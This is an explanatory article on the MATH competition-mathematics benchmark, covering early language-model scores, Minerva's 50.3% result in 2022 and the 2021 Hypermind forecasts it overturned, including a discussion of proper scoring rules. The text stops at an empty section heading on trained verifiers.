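# Minerva's 2022 Score on the MATH Benchmark and the Forecasts It Overturned

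## The benchmark, the models and how forecasts are scored

MATH is a set of 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions, which researchers at UC Berkeley released in 2021 as a test for AI systems. In August 2021, the highest published accuracy on it was 6.9%. Forecasters in a paid contest that August and September gave a median forecast of 12.7% for 30 June 2022, meaning they thought the result was as likely to be above that figure as below it. On that day, Google published Minerva, a language model with extra training in mathematics and science. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) reported its score of 50.3% in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*. On the 5,000 problems in the test part of MATH, the three percentages amount to roughly 345, 635 and 2,515 right answers.

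### The problems in MATH

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark meant to test problem solving rather than calculation. Earlier mathematical tests for language models contained many exercises such as sorting four numbers or evaluating a formula at zero, and large models could already do most of them. MATH uses competition problems, which usually don't indicate which method will work. The solver has to choose one and then carry out several steps without a mistake.

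The problems span decades and come from the AMC 10 and AMC 12 (two papers of the American Mathematics Competitions), the AIME (the harder invitational exam for students who do well in those) and other contests. They cover seven subjects: prealgebra, algebra, number theory, counting and probability, geometry, intermediate algebra and precalculus. Each problem also has a difficulty level from 1 to 5, on a scale from Art of Problem Solving, an online community for competition mathematics. Levels are relative to the subject, so a level 1 precalculus problem may be harder than a level 1 prealgebra problem. AIME problems are level 5. Hendrycks and colleagues assigned 7,500 problems to training and 5,000 to testing, and every problem has a full written solution. Diagrams appear as drawing code so that text-only models can process them.

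In one of the shorter problems, Tom has one red, one green and one blue marble and three identical yellow ones, and the task is to find how many different pairs he can pick. The answer is 7, because there is one pair of yellows and the four colours give 4 × 3 / 2 = 6 pairs of two different colours. Choosing two marbles out of six gives 15, which is too high because it treats the yellow marbles as distinct.

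Only the final answer is scored. Each solution marks that answer with a formatting command that draws a box around it, and a program compares the model's boxed answer with the correct one. The program ignores spaces, allows units to be included or left out, treats 0.5 and 1/2 as the same number and accepts the factors of a polynomial in any order. The problems aren't multiple choice, so a blind guess is rarely right.

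The drawback of this method is that it accepts right answers reached by bad reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues give an example that asks for the smallest value of (a² + b²)/(a − b), where a and b are positive, a is greater than b, and ab = 8. Writing d for a − b turns the expression into d + 16/d, which has its smallest value, 8, at d = 4. The model's solution contained a series of false inequalities but still gave 8 as its boxed answer, so it counts as correct under the benchmark's rule.

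To get a rough idea of human performance, Hendrycks and colleagues gave 20 randomly chosen test problems to six university students of computer science, who had one hour and no calculator. One problem asked which number other than 15 has the square 225, and another asked for the minimum of a sum of two square roots, one of which contained another root. A student who dislikes mathematics solved 8 of the 20, or 40%. A student with no strong feelings about it solved 13, and two who like it solved 14 and 15. A student with a perfect AMC 10 score and several appearances at the USA Mathematical Olympiad solved 18. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad also solved 18, or 90%, and made small arithmetic errors on the other two.

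These marks are weak evidence about people in general. Four of the six participants were authors of the paper, and the other two were friends or acquaintances. The time limit allowed three minutes per problem. The test was also coarse, with each of its 20 problems worth five percentage points. A score of 8 out of 20 is consistent with a true accuracy of about 22% to 61%, and 18 out of 20 with about 70% to 97% (95% confidence intervals). Minerva's 50.3% lies within the range for the student who dislikes mathematics, so 20 problems are too few to show which of the two would do better on the whole test.

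AI scores later rose past all six marks. Barnett (2021), in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus to predict the record at the start of 2025, which turned out to be 94.8%.

### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model is a program that takes in text and returns a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word fragment or a symbol. GPT-2 is a language model from OpenAI, released in 2019. In the version that held the 6.9% record, every digit was a separate token, so the number 225 was three tokens.

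Suppose such a model receives the marble problem followed by the words "Final Answer:". It might give a probability of 50% to the token "1" and 30% to "7". If the program always picks the most probable token, it outputs "1" and adds it to the text, and the model then calculates probabilities for the next token. The most probable token may now be "5", followed by one that ends the answer. The result is 15, the wrong answer someone would get by forgetting that the yellow marbles look alike.

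The program can also draw each token at random, in proportion to its probability. The same model would then start with "7" in about three runs out of ten, and its answer to a question would vary between runs.

Each token a model writes becomes part of its input for the next one. A model that first writes "two yellows: 1 way" and "two different colours: 6 ways" therefore has both numbers in its input when it gets to the final answer, and only has to add them. Researchers call writing out intermediate steps like these chain-of-thought. The steps help only if they are right, since an early mistake also becomes input for everything after it.

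The model calculates these probabilities using a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The number of parameters is a measure of a model's size. The record-holding GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters (1.5B for short), the largest version of its successor GPT-3 had 175B, and the largest Minerva had 540B. Before training, the parameters hold no useful information. Training compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually comes next at each point in a large body of text, and adjusts each parameter slightly to make that token more probable. After billions of tokens, the model is good at continuing the kinds of text it was trained on.

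This procedure teaches a model mathematics only as far as mathematical skill helps it predict the next token. Such skill seldom helps with ordinary web text because, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, mathematics makes up only a small fraction of what is online. A model's mathematical ability therefore depends on what text it was trained on as well as on its number of parameters.

A tester can get a trained model to answer in the required form by fine-tuning it or by giving it a few-shot prompt. Fine-tuning continues the training on examples of the task, such as the 7,500 training problems of MATH, and so changes the model's parameters. A few-shot prompt puts a handful of solved examples before the question, and the model continues the pattern with its parameters unchanged. For GPT-3, Hendrycks and colleagues used eight problems with their answers and left out the worked solutions for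 lack of space.

Minerva's prompt contained four problems with worked solutions. In one, Terrell usually lifts two 20-pound weights 12 times and wants to know how many times he must lift two 15-pound weights to lift the same total. The solution calculates the total as 2 × 12 × 20 = 480 pounds, then divides it by the 30 pounds of each new lift to get 16. It repeats this answer in a fixed closing sentence. A model that copies this pattern writes out its steps and puts its answer where a grading program can find it.

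### How forecasters state a number, and what a score rewards

A numerical forecast is more useful when it includes how sure the forecaster is. For example, a forecaster might predict that next year's record score on a benchmark will be 13%, with a 90% credible interval from 8% to 22%. The 13% is the median, so the forecaster thinks the result is equally likely to fall above or below it. The interval means the forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance that the result will be between 8% and 22%. The remaining 10% is usually split evenly, with a 5% chance of a result below 8% and a 5% chance of one above 22%.

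A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and the result into a single number. The rule that contest organisers choose affects what people report. If organisers paid for every result that landed inside a forecaster's interval, everybody would state an interval from 0% to 100%. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if forecasters can expect their best score when they report the probabilities they really believe, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. A strictly proper rule gives forecasters no reason to misstate their beliefs, and it also rewards them for thinking the probabilities through.

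The interval score is a simple proper rule. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain it as a guide to judging forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths. It adds the width of the interval to a penalty for a miss, and lower scores are better. With u and l for the upper and lower ends, y for the result, and α for the chance that the interval leaves outside (0.1 for a 90% interval), the score is

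(u − l) + (2/α) × (the distance from y to the nearer end, if y lies outside).

For a 90% interval the factor 2/α is 20. The invented forecast of 8% to 22% scores 14 if the result is 18%. If the result is 30%, eight points above the upper end, the score is 14 + 20 × 8 = 174. A more cautious forecast of 5% to 40% would score 35 in both cases.

This rule favours honest forecasts. Suppose a forecaster considers raising the upper end of the interval by one point. The extra width always adds 1 to the penalty, but the change removes 20 if the result lies above the new end. Raising the end therefore reduces the expected penalty as long as the forecaster thinks the chance of such a result is greater than 1 in 20. The best upper end is the value that the forecaster believes has a 5% chance of being too low, which is where an honest 90% interval ends. The same argument holds at the lower end.

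Another proper rule, the logarithmic score, is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened. Higher is better. With natural logarithms, an outcome given a 20% probability scores −1.6, one given 1% scores −4.6, and one ruled out altogether scores minus infinity. The score does not depend on how near the forecast came, so it can disagree with the interval score when a result surprises everyone. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a count that turns out to be 190. One has an average of 60 and a wide spread, the other an average of 80 and a narrower spread. The first does better on the logarithmic score (−9.37 against −9.69) because its wider spread left slightly more probability at 190. The second does better on a weighted average of interval scores at several levels, where lower is better (87.8 against 103.9), because its values lay closer to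 the result.

A result falls in the tail of a forecast when it is far from the median, in a region to which the forecast gave little probability. *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, a review written after the contest's second year, places the first year's results in the "far right tail", well above nearly everything the forecasters had thought likely. A result just outside a 90% interval is not a serious failure, since even a good forecaster's results should fall outside that interval one time in ten. How bad a more distant miss is depends on how quickly the probability falls beyond the interval, which the interval alone does not determine. If the forecast is a bell curve with a median of 13% and a 5% chance of exceeding 22%, the chance of a result above 50% is less than one in a hundred billion. If the curve has the same two values but is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the chance is about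 one in 80,000, more than a million times higher.

Forecast and actual rises are hard to compare in percentage points, because a point does not mean the same thing everywhere on the scale. A rise from 1% to 2% doubles the number of right answers and a rise from 98% to 99% halves the number of wrong ones, while a rise from 50% to 51% hardly changes either. Log-odds account for this. For a score p, written as a fraction, the log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. The August 2021 record of 6.9% has log-odds of ln(0.069/0.931), or about −2.60, and a score of 50% has log-odds of zero. The steps from 1% to 2% and from 98% to 99% are each a rise of 0.70 in log-odds, and the step from 50% to 51% is a rise of 0.04.

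## Early 2021: the first MATH scores and the case for slow progress

Hendrycks and colleagues published the MATH benchmark and its first scores in March 2021. The best score was 6.9%, from a version of GPT-2 with 1.5B parameters. A version one fifteenth of that size scored 5.4%. The researchers took this small gap as a sign that increasing model size alone would not raise scores much, and estimated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to score 40%. Sixteen months later, Minerva scored 50.3% with 5.4 × 10¹¹ parameters.

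### The models and their training

OpenAI had trained both GPT-2 and GPT-3 on general text. Hendrycks and colleagues trained four GPT-2 models further, in two rounds. They first continued pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token, on AMPS (Auxiliary Mathematics Problems and Solutions), a large set of practice problems they had put together. They then fine-tuned each model on the 7,500 training problems of MATH.

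GPT-3 got only the few-shot prompt of eight problems. The group limited each reply to 20 tokens, which is enough for a final answer but not for the steps leading to it.

| Model | Parameters | AMPS pretraining | Fine-tuning on MATH | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.1B | yes | yes | 5.4% |
| GPT-2 | 0.3B | yes | yes | 6.2% |
| GPT-2 | 0.7B | yes | yes | 6.4% |
| GPT-2 | 1.5B | yes | yes | 6.9% |
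| GPT-2 | 1.5B | no | yes | 5.5% |
| BART | 0.4B | yes | yes | 4.9% |
| GPT-3 | about 2.7B | no | no | 2.9% |
| GPT-3 | 175B | no | no | 5.2% |

The group included BART, a language model with a different design, to see whether that design would do better. BART did slightly worse than the smallest GPT-2.

The largest GPT-3 has about 1,750 times as many parameters as the smallest GPT-2 and still scored lower. It also trailed the 1.5B GPT-2 in all seven subjects, narrowly in algebra (6.0% against 6.2%) and widely in precalculus (4.0% against 8.8%). The comparison shows that a little training on the right material could make up for a huge difference in size, but because the models were trained so differently, it doesn't show that size is useless. Fine-tuning alone was enough, since even the 1.5B GPT-2 that wasn't pretrained on AMPS outscored GPT-3.

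Some of the right answers may have been lucky guesses. The smallest GPT-2 scored higher in precalculus (7.3%), its best subject, than in prealgebra (5.2%), which is more elementary. One possible reason is that fine-tuning had taught it which answers are common in each subject. The 1.5B model, however, did better on easier problems, with about 15% right at level 1 and 4% at level 5.

The 1.5B model's confidence was a poor guide to which of its answers were right. The group measured confidence as the average probability the model gave to the tokens of its answer. This was typically close to 100%, even though more than nine in ten answers were wrong. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher confidence 68.8% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

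### The estimate of 10³⁵ parameters

The estimate assumes that accuracy rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of parameters. In other words, every tenfold increase in size adds the same number of percentage points. Hendrycks and colleagues stated this assumption and the result without the calculation, but their scores are enough to reconstruct it:

1. From 0.1B to 1.5B parameters, the score rose by 6.9 − 5.4 = 1.5 points.
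2. A factor of 15 amounts to log₁₀ 15 = 1.176 tenfold increases, so each tenfold increase added 1.5 / 1.176 = 1.28 points.
3. Getting from 6.9% to 40% takes another 33.1 points, or 33.1 / 1.28 ≈ 26 tenfold increases.
4. Multiplying 1.5 × 10⁹ parameters by 10²⁶ gives about 10³⁵.

Nobody could build a model of that size. Even if each parameter took up only one silicon atom, the silicon would weigh about 4.7 million tonnes.

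The estimate extrapolates too far from four small models. They span little more than one tenfold increase in size, and the estimate extends their trend by another 26 tenfold increases. The largest model solved only 75 more of the 5,000 problems than the smallest, so sampling error alone makes the slope very uncertain. If the two scores are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.56 to 2.44 percentage points. A gain of 0.56 points would put the requirement at about 10⁷⁹ parameters, while a gain of 2.44 points would put it at about 10²⁵. In number theory and intermediate algebra, the largest GPT-2 model scored lower than the smallest.

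The result also depends heavily on the assumption that the percentage of right answers rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase in size. The log-odds of a right answer might rise steadily instead. They went from −2.86 for the smallest GPT-2 to −2.60 for the largest, or 0.22 per tenfold increase. At that rate, reaching a score of 40%, which has log-odds of −0.41, would take about 10¹⁹ parameters. The four scores fit both assumptions about equally well, but the two estimates differ by a factor of 10¹⁶. Even the lower estimate is about twenty million times the size of Minerva, so both imply that increasing size alone was not a practical way to reach 40%.

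Later work on other benchmarks has favoured curves over straight lines. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* fits S-shaped curves to scores as training compute, the total amount of calculation used in training, grows. It does this for MMLU (a multiple-choice test of specialised knowledge) and BIG-Bench Hard (a set of difficult language tasks). An S-shaped curve is almost flat near the bottom and steep in the middle, so the slope at a score of 6% is a poor guide to the slope at 30%.

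Later models improved much faster on MATH. Denain reports in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* that accuracy on level 5 problems rises by around 17 points with each tenfold increase in compute, though with a lot of scatter. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 1.28 points, because compute depends on the amount of training text as well as the number of parameters. Newer models in the comparison also tend to beat older ones.

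The GPT-2 line was fairly accurate over a shorter extrapolation. The two GPT-3 models give almost the same slope as the GPT-2 models, 2.3 points for a 65-fold increase in size, or 1.27 points per tenfold increase. The GPT-2 line reaches 10.2% at 540B parameters, while Lewkowycz and colleagues measured 8.8% for PaLM, the general language model of that size from which Google made Minerva.

### Written solutions lowered the score

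Chain-of-thought ought to help on problems that take several steps, and Hendrycks and colleagues could test this using the worked solutions in MATH. Half of their fine-tuning examples paired the problem with only the final answer, and the other half included the full solution. The fine-tuned model could then produce either, depending on whether the prompt ended with "Final Answer:" or "Full Solution:".

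The 1.5B GPT-2 scored its record 6.9% when it gave only the answer, but 5.3% when it wrote out a solution first. That is 80 fewer right answers, a larger drop than sampling error would explain. The program that chose the output kept 20 candidate texts at each step for bare answers and only 10 for full solutions, which may have made some difference.

The group hypothesized that mistakes snowball, since a wrong step stays in the model's input. Even without this effect, small error rates add up over a long solution. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and a single wrong step spoils the answer. A model that gets each step right 75% of the time would reach the right answer in 0.75¹⁰ = 5.6% of cases, compared with 35% at 90% per step and 60% at 95%. Written solutions would therefore be nearly useless for a weak model and improve quickly once its steps became fairly reliable. Snowballing would make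 things worse for the weak model, because one mistake would also make the next more likely.

Two other results in the paper suggest that the problem was the quality of the steps. The 1.5B model scored 6.3% when the group fine-tuned it on final answers alone, so training on solutions added 0.6 points even though the model didn't write any during the test. Being given correct steps helped far more. A 0.7B GPT-2 that scored 6.4% unaided got about 40% when it received the official solution with only the final answer missing. It still failed on most problems with nearly all the work done for it, which shows how weak it was, although in some of these solutions the answer doesn't follow immediately from the text before it.

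*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* tested full solutions with only one model, the 1.5B-parameter GPT-2. Within a year, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) tested models of various sizes and found that writing out steps helped only at around 100B parameters. Smaller models produced "fluent but illogical" steps and, like GPT-2, did worse than when they answered directly.

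That threshold applied to the models of the time. *Let's Argue Both Sides* (2024) reports that chain-of-thought helped 62% of the small and medium-sized models in its tests, which did not include MATH. The smallest of them had 1.5B parameters, as many as the GPT-2 model that held the record in 2021. Better training likely explains why newer models of this size could use written steps.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested snowballing directly by varying the share of errors in a model's earlier replies and measuring its accuracy at a fixed later point. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, and larger models were no less prone to this. Their advantage in written solutions may therefore come from making fewer early mistakes rather than from being better at ignoring them.

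Someone reading about MATH in the summer of 2021 had none of this evidence. In the only published test of written solutions on the benchmark, writing them out had lowered the best model's accuracy. Hendrycks and colleagues added, however, that it could raise accuracy in principle, once models became more reliable and their own text stopped leading them to wrong answers.

### What AMPS and Math StackExchange added

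The more encouraging result came from AMPS, which contains 23 gigabytes of problems and solutions. More than 100,000 of the problems come from Khan Academy, a teaching website, and have worked solutions. They cover 693 types of exercise, from basic addition to Stokes' theorem, a result in university-level calculus. In one problem, the ratio of girls to boys in a history class is 9 to 6, and the task is to find how many of its 60 students are boys. The worked solution is to divide the class into four groups of 15, each with 6 boys, for a total of 24.

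Another 5 million problems come from 100 short programs that the group wrote in Mathematica, a software package for mathematics. One program multiplies random polynomials together to create problems about finding the greatest common divisor of two of them. Only 37 of the programs also write out the steps. To stop the machine-made problems from crowding out the others, the group raised the share of Khan Academy text fivefold and halved the share from Mathematica.

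Training on AMPS raised the 1.5B GPT-2's score from 5.5% to 6.9%, about as much as making the model 15 times bigger did. AMPS also let the 0.1B model match a model 130 times its size, a 13B model fine-tuned on MATH without AMPS.

Hendrycks and colleagues also tested whether other mathematical text would help as the practice problems in AMPS had. They used about 3 gigabytes of questions and answers from Math StackExchange, a website where people ask each other about mathematics. A 0.3B GPT-2 trained on both AMPS and this text scored 6.0%, against 6.2% with AMPS alone. They concluded that AMPS was more useful than varied mathematical text from the real world, and that adding gigabytes of such text did not help.

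The experiment was too small to support such a broad conclusion. The difference of 0.2 points is 10 problems out of 5,000. By the same rough calculation as before, sampling error means the true effect could be anything from a loss of 1.1 points to a gain of 0.7. The group tested the text on only one small model, and only in addition to AMPS. A larger model, or one trained without AMPS, might have learned more from it. Still, this was the only published result on how ordinary mathematical text from the web affected MATH scores, and it gave no reason to expect that more such text would help much.

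### The call for new algorithms

Hendrycks and colleagues concluded their summary by saying that "we will likely need new algorithmic advancements from the broader research community". At the end of the paper, they added that if existing trends continued, strong performance would also require conceptual breakthroughs.

Others drew similar conclusions. In *Import AI 240*, an issue of a newsletter about AI research, Clark (2021) presented MATH as an area where making models bigger doesn't help. Clark welcomed it as a test that large models couldn't pass and wrote that "we're a long, long way from solving it". Clark compared GPT-2 with GPT-3 by size but did not mention that only the GPT-2 models had received extra training in mathematics. At least one person told the Berkeley group that the dataset was pointless because its problems were far beyond what AI could do.

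Hendrycks and colleagues were right that larger models of the same kind would not be enough, but wrong to conclude that new algorithms were needed, because the training text could also change. Minerva learned by predicting the next token, as GPT-2 had, and Lewkowycz and colleagues describe their large collection of mathematical and scientific text as the main novelty of their work.

Whether Minerva also needed an algorithmic advance depends on how broadly one defines the term. Minerva wrote out its steps, and for its best score it produced many solutions to each problem and returned the most common final answer. Researchers developed both methods for large language models after the MATH paper came out, so the paper's call for new methods was partly right. But these methods only change how a trained model answers questions, and neither is the kind of conceptual breakthrough the paper called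 for.

The AMPS result was already evidence that better training text could raise scores as much as a large increase in model size. Hendrycks and colleagues presented it mainly as a reason for others to use their dataset. They reached their estimate of 10³⁵ parameters by varying only the size of the model and keeping the training text fixed.

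## August to September 2021: the forecasting contest

Five months after the MATH paper came out, 6.9% was still the record score. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, whose research group at UC Berkeley had released the benchmark, asked outside forecasters how quickly the score would rise. His group commissioned the forecasts from Hypermind, a company that runs forecasting contests and pays people for accurate predictions. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, funded the contest, which was called Arising Intelligence and closed at the end of September. Steinhardt later guessed that the main effect of this funding was that his group used Hypermind instead of Good Judgment, a rival forecasting company.

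### The six questions

Four of the six questions were about benchmarks. *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* reports that forecasters had to predict the record MATH score on 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The questions about the other three benchmarks used the same dates.

| Benchmark | Task | Crowd's median for June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | solve competition mathematics problems | 12.7% |
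| MMLU | answer multiple-choice exam questions, from high-school to professional level | 57.1% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | sort small images into ten classes after someone has altered them to mislead the program | 70.4% |
| Something Something v2 | recognise the action in a short video | 73.0% |

The four benchmarks covered rather different parts of the field. Adversarial CIFAR-10 measures robustness, meaning how well a system withstands deliberate interference, while the other three measure what a system can do under ordinary conditions. MATH had by far the lowest starting point; the MMLU record, by comparison, was already 49.8%.

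The last two questions were about training compute. One compared the largest experiments in the United States with the largest in China, and the other was about how fast the largest experiments would grow. *AI and Compute*, an earlier analysis, had found that the compute used in the largest experiments doubled about every three and a half months, or grew elevenfold each year.

### What counted as a record

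*AI Forecasting Two Years In*, Steinhardt's review of the 2023 round, defines the outcome as the highest accuracy that anyone had credibly claimed for a machine-learning system by the date in question. The system could be of any size and cost any amount to run, and its developers could report the score themselves. A single strong paper could therefore decide a question, even if every other system was far behind. A paper had to appear by 30 June to count for that year, so a delay of one day could change the outcome.

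The rules limited how a system could get its score. In the 2023 round, a method that added about ten points to the best MATH result didn't count because its developers had trained it on excluded data.

The rule on calculators was less settled. In a comment on *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, one of the people who had collected the human scores on MATH wrote that the forecasting questions assumed models could not use a calculator or run code. The commenter's reasons were that the human participants had worked without calculators, as contestants in the AMC and AIME must, and that code makes many AIME problems much easier. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a short program can often try all of them.

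Suppose a problem asks how many positive whole numbers below 1,000 are divisible by neither 5 nor 7. Someone working by hand has to notice that subtracting the 199 multiples of 5 and the 142 multiples of 7 removes the 28 multiples of 35 twice, so the answer is 999 − 199 − 142 + 28 = 686. A program can check all 999 numbers one by one. The solver still has to turn the problem into code, but the benchmark's designers wanted to measure a different skill.

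The commenter had spelled out this restriction in early 2022, under a Metaculus question about MATH. Another commenter objected that nothing in the question's text ruled out tools. The disagreement didn't affect the 2022 outcome, since Minerva worked without a calculator or code, but it shows how much a question's meaning can depend on unwritten assumptions.

### The participants and the money

Hypermind's regular forecasters make money by assigning accurate probabilities to future events, mostly in politics and economics. They usually start from how often similar events have happened, extend existing trends and compare experts' views. However, anyone could enter this contest.

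Steinhardt counted 60 to 70 participants. Eli Lifland, one of them, reports in *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020 2022* that he finished 70th out of 146 in the 2022 round. The figure of 146 may include people who answered only some of the questions.

The prizes totaled $30,000 over four years, or $5,000 for each of the six questions. The contest paid out $3,000 for the 2022 results and $12,000 for the 2025 results, leaving $15,000 for 2023 and 2024 combined. Steinhardt calculated that an average participant could expect about $80 per benchmark, or $20 a year for each. The amount for 2022 was lower. If Hypermind divided each year's money equally among the questions, the prize money for MATH that year was $500, or seven to eight dollars per person.

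Participants entered a probability distribution for each date, which made it possible to judge their uncertainty as well as their medians. Hypermind's web page limited the shapes they could enter and set a maximum width that varied between questions. A participant who commented on *AI Forecasting Two Years In* recalled that the page also displayed the current record. Forecasters later disagreed about how much of the error was due to the page and the small prizes.

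The fixed pot also gave participants a reason not to share their arguments. A proper scoring rule doesn't reward forecasters for explaining their beliefs, and an explanation that improves a competitor's forecast can reduce the explainer's own share of the pot. Lifland posted links to his reasoning under his forecasts and complained that the question pages contained very little other discussion. The crowd's median forecasts for MATH therefore came with almost no explanation, and Steinhardt, who had commissioned them, wondered how the forecasters had arrived at them.

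### The medians for MATH

The crowd's medians rose from 12.7% in 2022 to 52% in 2025.

| Date | Score | Right answers out of 5,000 | Gain in points | Log-odds | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 (actual record) | 6.9% | 345 | | −2.60 | |
| 30 June 2022 (median forecast) | 12.7% | 635 | 5.8 | −1.93 | 0.67 |
| 30 June 2023 (median forecast) | 21% | 1,050 | 8.3 | −1.32 | 0.60 |
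| 30 June 2024 (median forecast) | 31% | 1,550 | 10 | −0.80 | 0.52 |
| 30 June 2025 (median forecast) | 52% | 2,600 | 21 | 0.08 | 0.88 |

The expected gain in percentage points grows every year, and the last gain is more than three times the first, so Steinhardt described the forecasts as predicting accelerating progress. Most of the acceleration disappears in log-odds, where the gains shrink slightly over the first three steps and then rise in the final year. The first step covers only about ten and a half months, so its log-odds gain corresponds to a rate of roughly 0.77 a year.

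Both descriptions are correct. For a small change, the gain in the score p is about p(1 − p) times the gain in log-odds. That factor is 0.064 at a score of 6.9% and 0.25 at 50%, so the same small gain in log-odds raises the score about four times as much at 50%.

In August 2021 the best model gave 13.5 wrong answers for every right one. The median forecasts implied that this ratio would roughly halve each year, to 6.9 in 2022, 3.8 in 2023, 2.2 in 2024 and 0.9 in 2025.

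A constant yearly gain in log-odds fits these numbers well. Going from −2.60 in mid-August 2021 to 0.08 in June 2025 takes an average gain of 0.69 a year, and a straight line at that rate passes through 12% in 2022, 21% in 2023 and 35% in 2024. Only the crowd's 31% for 2024 is noticeably off the line. The forecasters may not have thought in these terms, but their medians are close to what someone would forecast if they expected the odds of a right answer to double each year.

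The crowd's 90% interval for June 2022 ended below 50.3%, so forecasters collectively gave a score that high a chance of less than one in twenty. The smooth series of medians doesn't show on its own that they expected smooth progress, because a modest chance of a sudden jump barely moves a median. A forecaster who saw a 10% chance of a score above 50% in the first year could still have had a median near 12%, but their 90% interval would have had to reach above 50%.

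### Steinhardt and Lifland expected less

In August 2021, Steinhardt wrote that he was surprised by how fast the forecasters expected progress to be. He had expected MATH to stay hard for some time. The forecast of a record above 50% within four years especially surprised him because he thought most people would score below 50%. He wrote that a system that solved more than half the problems would impress him, and one that solved 80% would impress him far more.

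Steinhardt extended the crowd's trend and found that it implied a score of 80% by about 2028. That date is, if anything, slightly late. At the average rate of 0.69 a year, the log-odds would rise from 0.08 to 1.39, which corresponds to 80%, in just under two years, or by the first half of 2027. He found a score of 80% by 2028 hard to believe, but he moved his views towards the crowd's and said he now expected more AI progress over the next four years than he had before. He did not give his own median for MATH, so how far below the crowd he started is unknown.

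Lifland, who did publish forecasts, disagreed with this adjustment. He predicted slower progress than the crowd on every question about its speed. He especially doubted the crowd's forecasts for MATH in 2025, because the problems looked extremely hard and the record was only 6.9%. His MMLU forecasts were also lower than the crowd's, but by a smaller margin. He thought Steinhardt was giving the crowd too much credit, because anyone could take part.

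This was a reasonable objection. A crowd's median tends to be more reliable than one person's guess when the members know different things and make different mistakes. Adding more people doesn't help much if most of them know little about machine learning and extend the same trend. Few forecasters published their reasons, so neither Steinhardt nor Lifland could tell which kind of crowd this was. Lifland thought the contest largely tested skill at turning a trend into a probability distribution.

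He had more specific reasons for his doubts about the compute questions. The doubling time of three and a half months came from a period when companies were rapidly increasing their spending on their largest experiments, and a comment on Metaculus had persuaded him that they would soon reach the limit of what they could afford. He also expected the largest American experiments to stay ahead of the Chinese ones, while the crowd's median forecast put China ahead by 2025.

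Lifland was an experienced forecaster who, according to *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020 2022*, held first place on the overall leaderboard of INFER, a forecasting platform where about 50 professionals competed in 2021. Before Minerva, his median date for an AI system to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2047. His scepticism about MATH was thus part of a broader view that mathematics would remain difficult for AI for a long time.

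He asked readers to focus mainly on his medians, because he would have made all his distributions much wider if Hypermind's page had allowed it. He later added that his 2022 MATH forecast hadn't reached the maximum width, and that 50.3% would very likely have been above his 95th percentile in any case.

### The Samotsvety forecast

Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a small group of forecasters with a strong record and a particular interest in AI, for a second opinion on MATH. Lifland was a member, and *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020 2022* reports that the team had come first in INFER's first two seasons.

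The arrangement differed from the contest. Steinhardt picked the group himself and paid its members a high hourly rate, about $2,500 in total regardless of the result, to forecast the MATH record in 2026. That was half of what the contest offered all its participants for four years of MATH forecasts. The group entered its distribution in Elicit, which let forecasters draw any shape, so they did not have to understate their uncertainty.

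They expected slower progress than the crowd did, although they were better paid, knew more about AI and had more freedom to choose the shape of their distribution. They gave about a 25% chance to a score above 50.3% in 2026. The crowd gave even odds to a score above 52% in June 2025, at least six months earlier.

This second forecast is evidence that the crowd's median was not low merely because its members were careless or underpaid. But it is a single forecast from a small group that included Lifland, so the group's forecast and his own may have relied on some of the same reasoning.

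### Why the forecasts looked fast in 2021

In August 2021, hardly anyone would have said the forecasters were predicting slow progress. Steinhardt, Lifland and Samotsvety all expected less than the crowd did, and a few months earlier Clark had used the word "unbeatable" for MATH in a headline. By the time Steinhardt (2022) looked back on the contest in a talk, *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, progress had been much faster than the forecasters had predicted.

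The published results didn't support a faster forecast either. All the known scores came from the paper that introduced the benchmark, so there was no history of improvement to extend. The only trend was a small gain from larger models, and the crowd's median forecasts were far above what it implied. The GPT-2 models had gained 0.22 log-odds per tenfold increase in size. At that rate, reaching 12.7% would have taken a model about a thousand times as large as the record holder, with some 1.6 trillion parameters, and reaching 52% would have taken one about a trillion times as large as the record holder.

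Hendrycks and colleagues had estimated that a model would need 10³⁵ parameters to score 40%. If the log-odds rise steadily between the crowd's medians for 2024 and 2025, the forecast passes 40% in December 2024, little more than three years after the contest closed. The forecasters must therefore have expected most of the improvement to come from something other than size.

Even allowing for hindsight, the forecasts were partly at fault. With only one paper and no history to go on, forecasters had good reason to be very unsure, and they could have given a wide distribution while keeping a low median. There was also a warning from another benchmark. *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020 2022* mentions SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks on which AI systems overtook the human score about a year and a half after its release. MATH would be almost sixteen months old on 30 June 2022.

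## October 2021 to June 2022: new methods published before the deadline

The forecasting contest closed at the end of September 2021, nine months before the first date for which its forecasters predicted a MATH score. During those months, researchers at OpenAI and Google published several methods that sharply raised scores on simpler mathematics problems, and Google announced PaLM, the model it would turn into Minerva. The earliest of these papers came out in October 2021, too late for the contest's forecasters, but people who made forecasts in the spring of 2022 could have read nearly all of them. None of the new methods was published with a score on the full MATH test, however, and the highest published score was still 6.9% the day before Minerva appeared.

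### Trained verifiers

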